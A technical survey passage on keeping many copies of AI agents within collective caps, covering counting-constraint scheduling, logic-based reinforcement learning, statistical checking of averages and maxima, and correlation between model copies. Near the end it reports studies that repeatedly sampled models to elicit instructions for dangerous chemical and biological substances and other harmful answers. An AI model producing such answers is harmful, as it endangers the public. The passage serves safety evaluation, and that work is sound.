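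## Experiments that build policies to respect a cap

A timetable is easy to write by hand if five groups of 200 copies only have to take turns connecting, but much harder if each copy also has its own requirements, such as a backlog it must clear in time. Researchers have used computers to construct such timetables for household appliances, which pose the same problem.

*Control Synthesis for Permutation-Symmetric High-Dimensional Systems With Counting Constraints* (Nilsson and Ozay, 2017) studies air conditioners, refrigerators and water heaters that switch on and off to stay near a set temperature. The owners accept small deviations from that temperature, so an electricity company can choose when each appliance runs. Every appliance must stay within its temperature range, and the number running at once must stay below a limit to avoid overloading the grid. Earlier controllers made total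 demand follow a target, for example by broadcasting one set-point temperature to all the appliances, but put no hard limit on total demand.

Local quotas would again keep every appliance off, since a limit of 6,000 split among 20,000 appliances gives each only 0.3. In Nilsson and Ozay's model, an appliance that stays off warms towards 32 degrees, far above its permitted range.

### One model and a histogram

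Nilsson and Ozay define a counting constraint as a set X of state-action pairs and a limit R. At every step, at most R units may have a state-action pair in X.

Counting constraints cover several kinds of requirement. "At least 6,700 of the 20,000 appliances are on" means the same as "at most 13,300 are off". The temperature rule is a counting constraint with a limit of zero, because no appliance may be outside the range.

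The method starts with a finite model of one appliance. It divides the temperature range into small intervals. For each interval, it calculates which interval the appliance would reach after one step from the midpoint, both if it were on and if it were off. All similar appliances share this model, so its size doesn't depend on how many there are.

The model is approximate, but its errors don't build up, because the temperatures of two appliances that start slightly apart converge when both take the same actions. Nilsson and Ozay calculate a margin that covers the remaining error and small differences between appliances. In their experiment the margin is 0.2 degrees, so the method keeps the model between 21.5 and 23.5 degrees to guarantee that the real temperature stays between 21.3 and 23.7. Appliances that differ more need separate models.

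As in the counting abstraction, a histogram then records how many units are in each state. The difference is that the computer now also chooses the actions. Let w(q) be the number of units in state q, and let r(q, a) be the number of those that take action a. The rules for one step are

sum over a of r(q, a) = w(q)

next w(q) = sum of r(q′, a) over all q′ and a that lead to q

and each cap becomes

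sum of r(q, a) over all (q, a) in X ≤ R

All of these are linear equations or inequalities in whole numbers, so a standard integer linear programming solver can search for a solution. The number of unknowns depends on the number of states, actions and steps, not on N.

### Schedules that repeat forever

The caps must hold at every future step, but a solver can handle only finitely many. Nilsson and Ozay therefore look for schedules with an opening phase followed by cycles that repeat forever. For example, an appliance might run for two steps, stay off for five and end the cycle at its original temperature. The solver decides how many appliances to place at each position of each cycle.

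In one of their examples, a cycle has five positions, three of which count towards the cap. It holds 20 units, initially 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 at successive positions, and every unit moves forward one position per step. The counting positions hold 12 units at first, then 15, 13, 11 and 9, and then the sequence repeats. Checking five steps is therefore enough to show that they never hold more than 15.

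With four units at each position, the number would always be 12. Spreading units evenly around a cycle never raises the peak, so if an even spread breaks the cap, every other placement of the same number of units on that cycle does too. The timetable for email agents is a simple even spread, with 200 copies at each position of a five-step cycle, and copies connect at only one position.

If the cycles have different lengths, their combined pattern takes longer to repeat. With cycles of every length from 2 to 20, it repeats only after 232,792,560 steps. If two cycles' lengths have no common factor, their peaks eventually coincide, so the joint peak is the sum of the separate peaks. Nilsson and Ozay use this to treat the lengths 11, 13, 17 and 19 separately, which reduces the number of inequalities to check for each cap to 5,100.

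Copies can't always spread out evenly. Suppose 1,000 copies start at the same position of a five-step cycle and can only move to the next step. They will go round together forever and all connect at the same step. If each copy can also wait for a step, the copies can reach any arrangement. Nilsson and Ozay prove this for any model in which every state can be reached from every other and the lengths of all the cycles have no common factor above 1. But the theorem doesn't cover caps that apply while the copies are moving into place.

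If any schedule can respect the caps forever, a schedule with an opening phase and repeating cycles can do so too. There are only finitely many histograms, so one must recur, and the copies can then repeat what they did in between. However, the opening phase is only guaranteed to be no longer than the number of possible histograms, which is 501,501 steps for 1,000 copies with three states each. A solver that tries a short opening phase and a sample of cycles may therefore miss a solution that exists.

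### Rounding to whole units

Solvers work faster if they may use fractions, such as 200.2 units at one position. Someone must then round the answer, and rounding can push the count above the cap. Nilsson and Ozay give a rounding procedure for the repeating phase and prove that, if the cycle lengths have no common factor above 1,

rounded peak ≤ R + J + p

where J is the number of cycles and p is the total number of separate stretches of counting positions in them. The possible excess, J + p, doesn't depend on N.

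For example, suppose at most 20% of the copies may connect at once, and the timetable divides them into five groups. With 1,001 copies, the limit is 200.2, but one group must contain 201. With 1,000,001 copies, the limit is 200,000.2, but one group must contain 200,001. In both cases the excess is 0.8, which is within the bound of 2.

An operator can subtract J + p from the cap before solving, so that the rounded schedule stays within the original cap. This margin takes up a large share of a small deployment's cap. With 50 cycles that each have one counting stretch, the margin is 100, which is half of a cap of 200 but only 0.05% of a cap of 200,000.

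### Results for 20,000 appliances

Nilsson and Ozay tested the method by simulating two classes of 10,000 appliances, whose models had 1,600 and 1,200 states. They chose the starting temperatures at random, added a small random error to each appliance's behaviour, and sampled 50 cycles for each class. Each step lasted three minutes and the opening phase lasted an hour. The solver worked with whole numbers, so the result needed no rounding.

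In one simulation, at most 6,000 appliances could be on at once. In another, at least 6,700 had to be on. Both limits held, with every appliance between 21.3 and 23.7 degrees.

Separate formulas give 5,595 as the lowest limit any controller could achieve and 7,045 as the highest achievable minimum. Both figures are for a central controller that sees every temperature and can switch appliances arbitrarily fast. The limit of 6,000 is about 7% above the lowest achievable limit. Some gap is unavoidable because the method uses three-minute steps, safety margins and a limited choice of cycles. But Nilsson and Ozay did not look for the tightest cap their method could achieve, so it may be able to achieve one below 6,000.

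The scaling experiment used a different, purely mathematical system with two variables, two modes of operation and 4,941 model states. At most 55% of the units could use the same mode, and at most 55% could be on the same side of the state space. Every unit also had to keep visiting both sides. The table gives the average solution time over ten trials.

| Number of units | Time |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 s |
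| 1,000 | 11.1 s |
| 10,000 | 12.0 s |
| 100,000 | 12.8 s |
| 1 million | 11.5 s |
| 10 million | 13.2 s |
| 100 million | 13.0 s |
| 1 billion | 11.0 s |

The caps in this experiment were shares of the population, so they grew with N. A fixed cap of 200 units would have become impossible to meet as the population grew, because every unit had to use one of the two modes at every step.

### What the schedules assume

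The method requires knowing how the units behave and what state each one starts in. It fixes the schedules in advance and doesn't adjust them if something unexpected happens. Nilsson and Ozay contrast this with the more general problem of building a controller that reacts to events and works from many starting states. Their guarantee applies only at the three-minute steps. To keep an appliance within its temperature range between steps, the operator would have to set a narrower range.

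The limit on how many appliances run at once depends less on the model's accuracy than the temperature limit does. If every appliance follows its schedule, at most 6,000 will run at once even if the model predicts their temperatures badly. But a heatwave that the model doesn't cover could push the temperatures out of range.

The same applies to email agents. A schedule can guarantee the connection limit whatever arrives in their inboxes, as long as the surrounding software enforces it, but it can't guarantee that every copy clears its backlog unless the operator knows how many messages will arrive. Nilsson and Ozay's model allows each action only one outcome, apart from small errors. Models with several possible outcomes would describe an AI agent better, but they leave those to future work. These would need either a plan that allows for all the outcomes or a controller that reacts to them.

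### Caps combined with other requirements over time

Nilsson and Ozay also worked with Sahin on extending counting constraints to temporal logic. *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics* (2018) introduces a language called cLTL+ for the collective behaviour of robots, with a simpler fragment called cLTL. Unlike the counting version of HyperLTL, a temporal logic over counts needs no artificial marker for a limit on simultaneous connections, because the count can stand inside the temporal operators:

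□ (number of connected copies ≤ 5)

The operator can also combine counts, for instance by requiring that whenever at least ten copies have a backlog, at least three are eventually connected at once:

□ (copies with a backlog ≥ 10 → ◇ (connected copies ≥ 3))

The method again turns the requirements into an integer linear program and computes the robots' paths. *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics* reports that the method scales better with the number of robots than existing methods, but the method assumes that the robots are perfectly synchronized. Even small timing errors can break a cap that depends on copies taking turns. In the email timetable, if one group of 200 copies connects ten seconds before the previous group disconnects, the server receives 400 connections.

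### Why identical copies need different instructions

The appliance method works because it doesn't matter which appliances are on, only how many. But the resulting schedules must treat similar appliances differently.

N copies of a deterministic policy that start in the same state and receive the same inputs take the same action at every step, so at each step either all of them act or none does. If the cap is at least 1 but less than N, they can respect it only by never acting. To avoid this, the copies need randomness, separate identities or a coordinator.

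Randomness can make it unlikely that too many copies act at once, but doesn't rule it out. Suppose each of 1,000 copies picks one of five minutes at random in which to connect, and the limit is 200 connections per minute. Some minute will exceed the limit unless every minute gets exactly 200 copies, which has a probability of about 1.4 in a million. With six minutes to choose from, the probability of exceeding the limit falls to about 1.5%. If each copy keeps the same minute permanently, the operator can count the copies assigned to each minute before any of them connect, and repeat the draw if a minute has more than 200.

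Copies with identities do not need a draw. The operator can number the copies from 1 to 1,000 and have each copy divide its number by five and use the remainder to select its minute. All the copies still run the same policy, but they receive different inputs. This method guarantees the limit only if no two copies have the same number. If the operator started a second set of 1,000 copies with the same numbers, 400 copies would select each minute.

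In Nilsson and Ozay's method, a solver calculates how many appliances in each state should be on, and a coordinator chooses which ones. If 40 appliances are in the same state and 12 of them should be on, the coordinator can pick any 12. Those 12 then cool while the others warm up, so the two groups end up in different states.

Making these choices as the appliances run requires central coordination at every step. The coordinator can instead simulate the opening phase beforehand and give each appliance its own complete schedule, so that the appliances need no further communication. Two appliances with the same model and starting temperature can receive different schedules, which serve the same purpose as identities.

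AI agents usually receive different inputs, so their behaviour differs even without any of these measures. But an operator can't rely on this to enforce a cap, because a shared event such as an outage can prompt them all to act at once.

### Learning from a formula

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward, and doesn't require a model of how the system behaves. *HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) presents HypRL, a method that turns a HyperLTL formula into such a reward. It trains a separate policy for each trace variable in the formula, so it produces a team of different policies rather than many copies of one.

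If the formula contains "for some trace", HypRL treats that trace as a response to the traces named before it. For example, it turns "for every path of the firefighter there is a suitable path for the medic" into the problem of learning how the medic should respond to the firefighter.

The reward measures how far a group of traces is from breaking the formula. A condition of the form f < c scores c − f. Joining two conditions with "and" takes the lower of their scores, and "always" takes the lowest score over all steps. For example, a limit of five connections can be written as "the number of connections is always below six". A day that peaks at three connections then scores 3, and a day that peaks at eight scores −2.

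A policy can have a higher average score than another and still break the cap more often. Suppose one policy peaks at three connections on nine days out of ten and at eight on the other day. Its average score is 2.5, although it breaks the cap on the day it reaches eight. A second policy that peaks at five connections every day never breaks the cap, but its average score is 1. Training that maximizes the average score would select the first policy.

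Hsu and colleagues tested HypRL on tasks with two agents. In the task closest to a cap, both agents must reach their goals in a grid without colliding, so each cell may hold at most one agent. They compared HypRL with CQ-learning, an ordinary learning method, both alone and with a shield that blocks unsafe actions. The table shows the average number of steps and collisions on four maps after 1,000 training episodes.

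| Map | CQ-learning | With a shield | With HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 steps, 0.19 collisions | 17.4 steps, 0 collisions | 7.6 steps, 0.25 collisions |
| Pentagon | 36.5 steps, 0.28 collisions | 75.2 steps, 0 collisions | 11.9 steps, 0.53 collisions |
| SUNY | 12.0 steps, 0.01 collisions | 11.5 steps, 0 collisions | 12.5 steps, 0 collisions |
| MIT | 41.3 steps, 0.20 collisions | 33.5 steps, 0 collisions | 23.2 steps, 0 collisions |

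HypRL's agents reached their goals in far fewer steps on three maps. On ISR and Pentagon, they also averaged more collisions than agents trained with ordinary CQ-learning, though the results varied so much between runs that this difference may be due to chance. Only the shield prevented collisions on every map, but on Pentagon it made agents take about six times as many steps as HypRL's agents.

In another task, a firefighting agent and a medical agent had to put out fires and rescue victims while staying less than three cells apart. On a 3 × 3 grid, agents trained with HypRL needed about 144 steps to rescue everyone, compared with 787 for agents trained on hand-written rewards. HypRL's agents were 2.3 cells apart on average, which doesn't establish that they stayed within the limit at every step. HypRL also outperformed the baselines at collecting treasure and at a domino-matching puzzle.

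### Larger teams that see only part of the situation

HypRL's agents can observe the whole environment, and its policies are not fully decentralized. *HYPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents that see only part of the environment. Training uses information about the whole team, but afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. An agent that has to respond to the others can't see everything they do, so HyPOLE trains an additional network to predict their behaviour.

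Most of the experiments use battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, with teams of 3 to 24 units. Nine scenarios are standard, and five add noise to what the agents observe. Four other tasks involve a firefighting drone and a medical drone. The StarCraft formulas describe tactics such as attacking the same enemy or defending a narrow passage, so they don't test a cap on the team's total activity.

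Rafieioskouei and colleagues combined HyPOLE with four existing learning algorithms and compared each with the same algorithm using the game's standard reward. The largest improvement came in a scenario where six units defend a passage against 24 enemies. There, one of the algorithms, QMIX, reached a median win rate of about 60% with HyPOLE and less than 5% without it. In a noisy battle between teams of marines, HyPOLE won up to 25% of the games, while the standard versions won none. But in a battle of five marines against six, HyPOLE performed about as well as the standard versions.

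The results depended heavily on the formula. When the researchers removed the part that encouraged agents to shoot at enemies, the win rate fell to almost zero. A win rate doesn't measure how often the agents satisfied the formula, so to assess a cap, the operator would have to record how often the agents exceeded it, whether they won or not.

Both methods' theorems apply only if training finds the policies that maximize the probability of satisfying the formula, and even that maximum may be below 1. HyPOLE's theorems also require that the additional network accurately reconstruct the other agents' behaviour, and that each agent's best choice be part of the team's best choice. The experiments don't establish that the trained policies meet these conditions, so the policies carry no guarantee even if they score well in tests.

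Replacing "for every trace" with "for some trace" often helped the agents learn, but it can weaken a cap. In an example from Rafieioskouei and colleagues, a firefighting drone and a medical drone must stay close together until the firefighting drone reaches a certain cell. Each drone has two possible histories, and one of the four combinations breaks the rule. The formula scores 0.75 if it covers every history of both drones, but 1 if it only requires some suitable history of the medical drone for each history of the firefighting drone. Even with a score of 1, the medical drone could still follow the unsuitable history and break the rule.

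## Estimating a cap from sampled runs

An operator can treat the policy as a black box, run it many times and record the results. They can then use statistical theory to bound how far those results are likely to be from the policy's long-run behaviour. This works even though nobody can list the states of a large neural network, or read from its weights how many emails an agent will send tomorrow.

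A limit on an average is hyperliveness, so no finite set of logs strictly refutes it. But if the logs are a large random sample of the policy's runs and their mean is far above the limit, the policy almost certainly breaks it. An arbitrary collection of logs wouldn't support that conclusion.

### Quantitative Hyper-Logic

Ahmadian and Torfah designed their logic, Quantitative Hyper-Logic (QHL), for black boxes. It has three quantifiers over traces:

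| Quantifier | Value |
|---|---|
| E π. f(π) | The mean of f, with each trace weighted by its probability |
| MAX π. f(π) | The highest value of f on any trace that can occur |
| MIN π. f(π) | The lowest value of f on any trace that can occur |

A QHL formula returns a number, which the operator compares with the cap. In E π. c(π) ≤ 10, which limits a copy's average daily messages to 10, the QHL formula is just E π. c(π).

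A quantifier can also cover only some of the traces. For example, an operator could restrict E to days with a product recall. The tester then discards every run without a recall, a method called rejection sampling. If recalls happen on one day in 1,000, the tester needs about 100,000 runs to collect 100 with a recall.

Formulas may compare several traces, which the tester draws independently. QHL can't multiply expected values, but it can still express the variance of a copy's cost as

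E π₁. E π₂. ½ (c(π₁) − c(π₂))²

It can express HyperLTL requirements too. Let f be 1 if the traces meet a condition and 0 if they don't. "For every trace" becomes MIN, "for some trace" becomes MAX, and the requirement holds if the result is 1.

The sampling method works with traces up to a fixed length, so a test of one-day runs gives no information about what a copy does on its second day.

### Averages and Hoeffding's inequality

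For the quantifier E, Ahmadian and Torfah use Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result that limits how far the mean of a sample is likely to be from the true mean. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Find an interval from a to b that is certain to contain the cost of every run.
2. Choose a margin of error ε and an acceptable error probability δ.
3. Calculate the number of runs, N ≥ (b − a)² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).
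4. Draw N independent runs and average their costs.

The average is then within ε of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. For a cost between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.01 and an error probability of one in a million, this gives

N ≥ ln(2,000,000) / (2 × 0.01²) = 14.51 / 0.0002 ≈ 72,500

If an email agent can send between 0 and 50 messages a day, the same number of runs is enough to estimate its daily mean to within half a message. If the sample mean is 9.3, we can conclude, with the same tiny probability of error, that the true mean is at most 9.8, which is below the limit of 10.

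Increasing confidence takes few extra runs compared with increasing precision. At an error probability of 5%, the tester needs about 18,400 runs. Making the error probability 50,000 times smaller quadruples the number of runs, and so does merely halving the margin of error.

The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the neural network or on how many different traces it can produce. If each run takes a minute, 72,500 runs take 50 days if done one after another, or about 73 minutes if done 1,000 at a time.

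The result depends on the interval in step 1, which the tester can't learn from the sample. In the email example, the interval could come from mail software that rejects a copy's fifty-first message of the day. Suppose there is no such limit, and one run in a million sends 100 million messages. These runs raise the mean by 100 messages, but a sample of 72,500 runs has a 93% chance of containing none of them.

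The runs must also come from the same conditions as the deployment.

### Maxima and extreme value theory

The largest cost in a sample is usually below the true maximum. To estimate the difference, Ahmadian and Torfah use extreme value theory, which describes how the highest values of a random quantity become rarer towards the top. The procedure for MAX has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of runs and choose a high threshold u, such as the cost that 95% of the runs stay below.
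2. For each run above the threshold, record the excess, which is its cost minus u.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses. This is a family of curves with a scale σ, which measures how widely the excesses spread, and a shape ξ, which measures how quickly they die out.
4. If ξ is negative, the curve ends at a finite point, and the estimated maximum is u − σ/ξ. Otherwise the estimate is infinite.
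5. Calculate the margin of error of this estimate, and draw more runs until the margin is at most ε.

A threshold of 40 messages with σ = 2 and ξ = −0.25 gives an estimated maximum of 40 + 2/0.25 = 48. The tester can't calculate the number of runs needed in advance, but the margin is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. If 10,000 runs give a margin of 3 messages, a margin of 1 will take about 90,000. The procedure for MIN is the same but uses the lowest values instead of the highest.

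Ahmadian and Torfah state the same guarantee for maxima as for means, but the guarantee for maxima has a weaker basis. The one for means uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds exactly for any sample size. For maxima, the fitted curve is only an approximation that improves as the threshold approaches the true maximum, and the margin of error uses a second approximation that improves with the number of runs. The standard theory behind that margin also requires ξ to be above −½, which excludes some simple cases, such as a uniform distribution between zero and a fixed maximum, where ξ is −1.

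A bigger problem for AI agents is that the worst runs may have a different cause from the merely bad ones. Suppose an agent normally sends up to 30 messages a day, but on one day in a million it gets into a loop of replies and sends 5,000. A sample of 100,000 days would have about a 90% chance of missing the loop. The curve would then describe only normal days and put the maximum near 30.

### When every run passes

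Fitting a curve to the excesses doesn't work if each run simply passes or fails, because all the excesses are then equal. For this case Ahmadian and Torfah use a simpler test. If any run fails, the tester stops, since that run proves a failure is possible. If N runs all pass, the tester concludes that the failure rate is below ε, provided that

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ

The left side is the probability that a policy with failure rate ε passes N independent runs by luck.

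Suppose 10,000 runs all pass and δ is 5%. The formula gives ε ≈ 0.0003, so the policy may still fail in up to about 3 runs in 10,000. Over a million runs, that would be up to about 300 failures. If 1,000 copies each do one run per day, they reach a million runs in less than three years. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million runs without a failure.

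In QHL, MAX is 1 if even one possible trace fails. The test returns 0 if no sampled trace fails, which is weaker than a MAX of 0 because it means only that failing traces probably have a combined probability below ε.

Sampling can miss a violation that an exact check finds, as it did in one of Ahmadian and Torfah's experiments. They checked a data bus, which carries signals between the components of a device, against the requirement that a message's address not affect the data line. An exact model checker found a violation. Their sampling tool, SVHyper, drew 90,000 samples with ε = 0.05, found none and reported that the requirement held.

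### Combining quantifiers

Many formulas contain one quantifier inside another. In the password example, MAX ranges over the attacker's guesses, and for each guess, E estimates how often it would succeed. Every guess needs its own sample of users, and the error in each of these estimates affects the estimate of the maximum.

The method divides the margin of error ε equally among the quantifiers. It also halves the error probability δ at each quantifier, using one half for that quantifier's own sampling error and sharing the other among the estimates inside it. For E, the number of inner estimates is fixed in advance, so each gets an equal share. For MAX and MIN, the number is unknown, so the jth estimate gets the fraction 6/(π²j²), and these fractions never add up to more than 1, however long the sampling continues.

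Ahmadian and Torfah tested SVHyper on three simulated systems with δ = 0.05. One was the password system. For the other two, they estimated how much a chip's power consumption could reveal about a secret key, and the smallest number of distinct senders in a batch of messages from an anonymity network. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Margin ε | Samples | Time | Estimate | True value |
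|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords, dictionary of 10⁴ | 0.02 | 17.1 million | 142 s | 0.188 | 0.185 |
| Passwords, dictionary of 10¹² | 0.02 | 37.1 million | 322 s | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| Chip, 4-bit register | 4 mV | 0.64 million | 2 s | 7.22 mV | 7 mV |
| Chip, 16-bit register | 4 mV | 341 million | 1,364 s | 21.23 mV | 22 mV |
| Anonymity network, batches of 6 | 2 senders | 0.13 million | 0.4 s | 3.0 | 3 |
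| Anonymity network, batches of 15 | 1.5 senders | 20.9 million | 55 s | 3.97 | 4 |

Every estimate was well within its margin, although some margins are wide compared with the values. The password results show the main advantage of sampling. When the dictionary became 100 million times larger, the number of samples only about doubled.

The simulations produced more than 100,000 samples per second. If an AI agent took a minute per run, 17 million consecutive runs would take about 32 years. A cap on average cost takes much less work to check because it has only one quantifier.

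### Testing a threshold without estimating the value

An operator may only need to know whether a probability is above or below a threshold. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* uses a sequential probability ratio test for this. After each run, the tester updates a score that compares two hypotheses, and stops as soon as the evidence for one of them is strong enough.

Suppose an operator wants to know whether the fleet exceeds its daily cap on fewer than 1% of days. The test can compare a rate of 0.5% with a rate of 1.5%, with a 1% chance of error in each direction. Each run simulates one day of the whole fleet. If no day exceeds the cap, the test ends after 455 runs with the result that the rate is below 1%. Each day over the cap delays that result by about 109 runs, and five such days within the first 90 would lead to the opposite result. Estimating the rate to within 0.5 percentage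 points at 99% confidence with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 106,000 runs.

The saving requires the true rate to lie outside the indifference region, which is the range between the two hypotheses. If the rate is 1.1%, the test may return either verdict and its error limits don't apply.

The method handles formulas about several independent paths of a Markov chain, sums of probabilities, and probabilities inside other probabilities. It gave the correct answer in all four of its case studies, which come from computer security: a timing leak in a chat server, an anonymity protocol, a program with parallel threads, and a randomized cache.

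*Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2019) removes the need to know an indifference region by calculating the statistical significance of the evidence directly. Its logic also covers signals that vary continuously, such as temperature, and systems with uncertain parameters. A physical system with an embedded controller is closer to a deployed agent than a small Markov chain is, but the paper's requirements also concern probabilities over separate executions.

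Ahmadian and Torfah repeated the four security studies with SVHyper and reached the same verdicts. SVHyper generally used more samples, but it reports the size of a difference as well as a yes or no.

The reported size shows when a verdict is close. The chat server's probability of finishing within a time limit had to differ by at most 0.01 between two secret keys. With a margin of error of 0.01, SVHyper estimated differences of 0.173, 0.248 and 0.011 for three time limits. The first two clearly break the requirement. The third is compatible with any true difference from 0.001 to 0.021, so it doesn't settle whether the server leaks information at that time limit.

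### Why an average doesn't settle a total

An accurate mean for one copy gives the expected total for any number of copies, but not how far the total varies from day to day. For N copies whose costs each have standard deviation σ, with correlation ρ between each pair of copies, the total's variance is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

variance of the total = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²

standard deviation of the total = σ √( N (1 + (N − 1)ρ) )

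Suppose 10,000 copies each have a mean cost of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cap on the total is 10,500. The expected total is 10,000 in every row of the table. The last column uses a normal approximation for the distribution of the total.

| Correlation between copies | Standard deviation of the total | Distance from the mean to the cap | Probability of exceeding the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
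| 0 | 100 | 5 standard deviations | about 1 in 3.5 million |
| 0.001 | 332 | 1.5 standard deviations | 7% |
| 0.01 | 1,005 | 0.5 standard deviations | 31% |

An event that is practically impossible without correlation happens almost every third day when the correlation is 0.01. As with the agents that all react to one news event, the two cases look the same in separate runs of one copy.

Adding copies doesn't help either. As N grows, the standard deviation of the mean cost per copy approaches σ√ρ, which is 0.1 here, and never falls below it. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit for the share of agents that answer a question correctly.

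A correlation of 0.01 can easily arise from a shared cause. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) gives a way to calculate such a correlation. Repeated calls to a model are independent given their shared input, but the probability of success varies between inputs, so the calls are correlated overall.

Applied to the email agents, the "input" is whatever is happening in the world on a given day. Suppose each agent sends a bulk message with probability 0.1 on most days and 0.3 on one day in 40. The overall probability is 0.105, and

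ρ = (variance of the daily probability) / (0.105 × 0.895) = 0.000975 / 0.094 ≈ 0.01

The same reasoning applies to the 72,500 runs that Hoeffding's inequality requires. If the tester draws all of them from one day's news, they are independent given that news, and their average approaches that day's mean. To estimate the long-run mean, the tester must choose a day at random separately for each run.

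Comparing 1,000 independent pairs of copies gives an estimate of the correlation with a standard error of about 0.03, which is too large to detect a correlation of 0.01. Observing the total is far more sensitive. In the example with 10,000 copies, the total varies by about 1,005 a day instead of 100. If the variation is spread over all days, a dozen days are enough to make the difference obvious. If it comes from a surge on one day in 40, there is a 74% chance that a dozen days include no surge.

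Sampling joint runs avoids having to estimate the correlation. If over(r) is 1 when the total in joint run r exceeds 10,000 messages and 0 otherwise, the operator can check

E r. over(r) ≤ 0.01

with the methods already described. This counts every form of dependence that occurs in the runs, but each sample now requires the whole fleet. For 1,000 agents, 72,500 joint runs amount to 72.5 million agent-days. If the operator only watches the real deployment, 300 days without a violation show, at 95% confidence, that the cap fails on at most about 1% of days, assuming the days are independent and conditions don't change.

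### Measured correlations between copies of one model

Recent experiments confirm that copies of one language model behave almost independently on a given question and very similarly across questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied small models' rough numerical estimates. Around their shared average for a question, the errors of two copies had correlations between −0.010 and 0.032. But the copies tended to overestimate or underestimate the same questions, so across questions the errors in their single answers had correlations of about 0.9 in three of the four data sets and 0.73 in the fourth.

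Other correlations measured on shared questions are similarly high. In simulated prediction markets, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.68 between agents running on the same model, with values from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral among the model families it reports. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times and found correlations from 0.50 to 0.93 across 21 combinations of model and prompt.

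A common way to express this is the effective sample size,

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

which is the number of independent copies whose average would vary as much as the average of N correlated ones. Ten agents in the prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. The 10,000 copies with a correlation of only 0.01 are worth about 99.

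Repeating a run can create false confidence. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that a majority vote over independent runs would quickly become reliable as runs are added. But in its experiments, Claude voted the same way in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters it represented, so more runs could not remove its errors.

Varying the prompts or mixing models may not help much. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) did not find the expected benefit from assigning different reasoning strategies to different attempts at competition mathematics. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that adding agents or varying prompts cannot remove an error component that all the agents share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine different models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items,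 whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models that are individually accurate or come from the same developer.

Almost all of these experiments gave every copy the same question and recorded whether its answer was right, so their figures don't directly apply to the total cost of agents with different inboxes. They do show how little overlap between tasks is needed to produce a given average correlation. Suppose 10,000 copies work in 68 groups of about 147, each group faces one shared question, and different groups are independent. If the correlation inside each group is 0.68, the average correlation over all pairs of copies is about 0.01.

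*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) comes closer to measuring a combined effect. In simulated financial markets with adversarial information, language-model agents failed together, which made their tracking error five to seven times that of a baseline with only random noise. The paper's theory predicts that this risk persists as the population grows, but the experiments did not test larger populations.

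Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, warns that the estimated similarity between models can almost disappear under a different definition of independence or a different selection of models and questions. For instance, an analyst might exclude agreement that arises because some questions are hard for every model. That choice matters when judging whether models are too similar, but a cap doesn't require it, because the variance of the total depends on the full correlation, whatever causes it. The selection of situations still matters for a cap, since a correlation measured on quiet days may be far lower than the correlation during an outage.

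### Forecasting rare behaviour at deployment scale

The limit of 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 clean runs depends only on whether each run failed. A tester can learn more by measuring how close each input came to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with the elicitation probability, the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour.

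The method measures this probability, p, for a few hundred queries and converts it to a score, −ln(−ln p). It takes the ten highest scores, fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high, and extends the line to larger deployments. For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries typically has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. At that size, the worst query would produce the behaviour about one time in ten, although a test of 100 queries would almost never reveal it.

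Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted all the scores, not just the highest, was too low 72% of the time.

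They also forecast the aggregate risk, which is the probability that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the probability of breaking a cap of zero on the whole deployment. Forecasts from 1,000 queries for up to 500,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 on a log10 scale, a factor of about 20. The simpler method's error was 2.5, a factor of about 300. A cap above zero needs a different calculation, because an operator who tolerates five incidents a day has to know how likely a sixth is.

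The forecasts assume that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries, an assumption that fails when users adapt their requests to the model. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate, although a smaller experiment with sampled answers also gave accurate forecasts. The tests covered at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast for billions of queries extrapolates well beyond the tested range.

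Measuring very small probabilities takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely response, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

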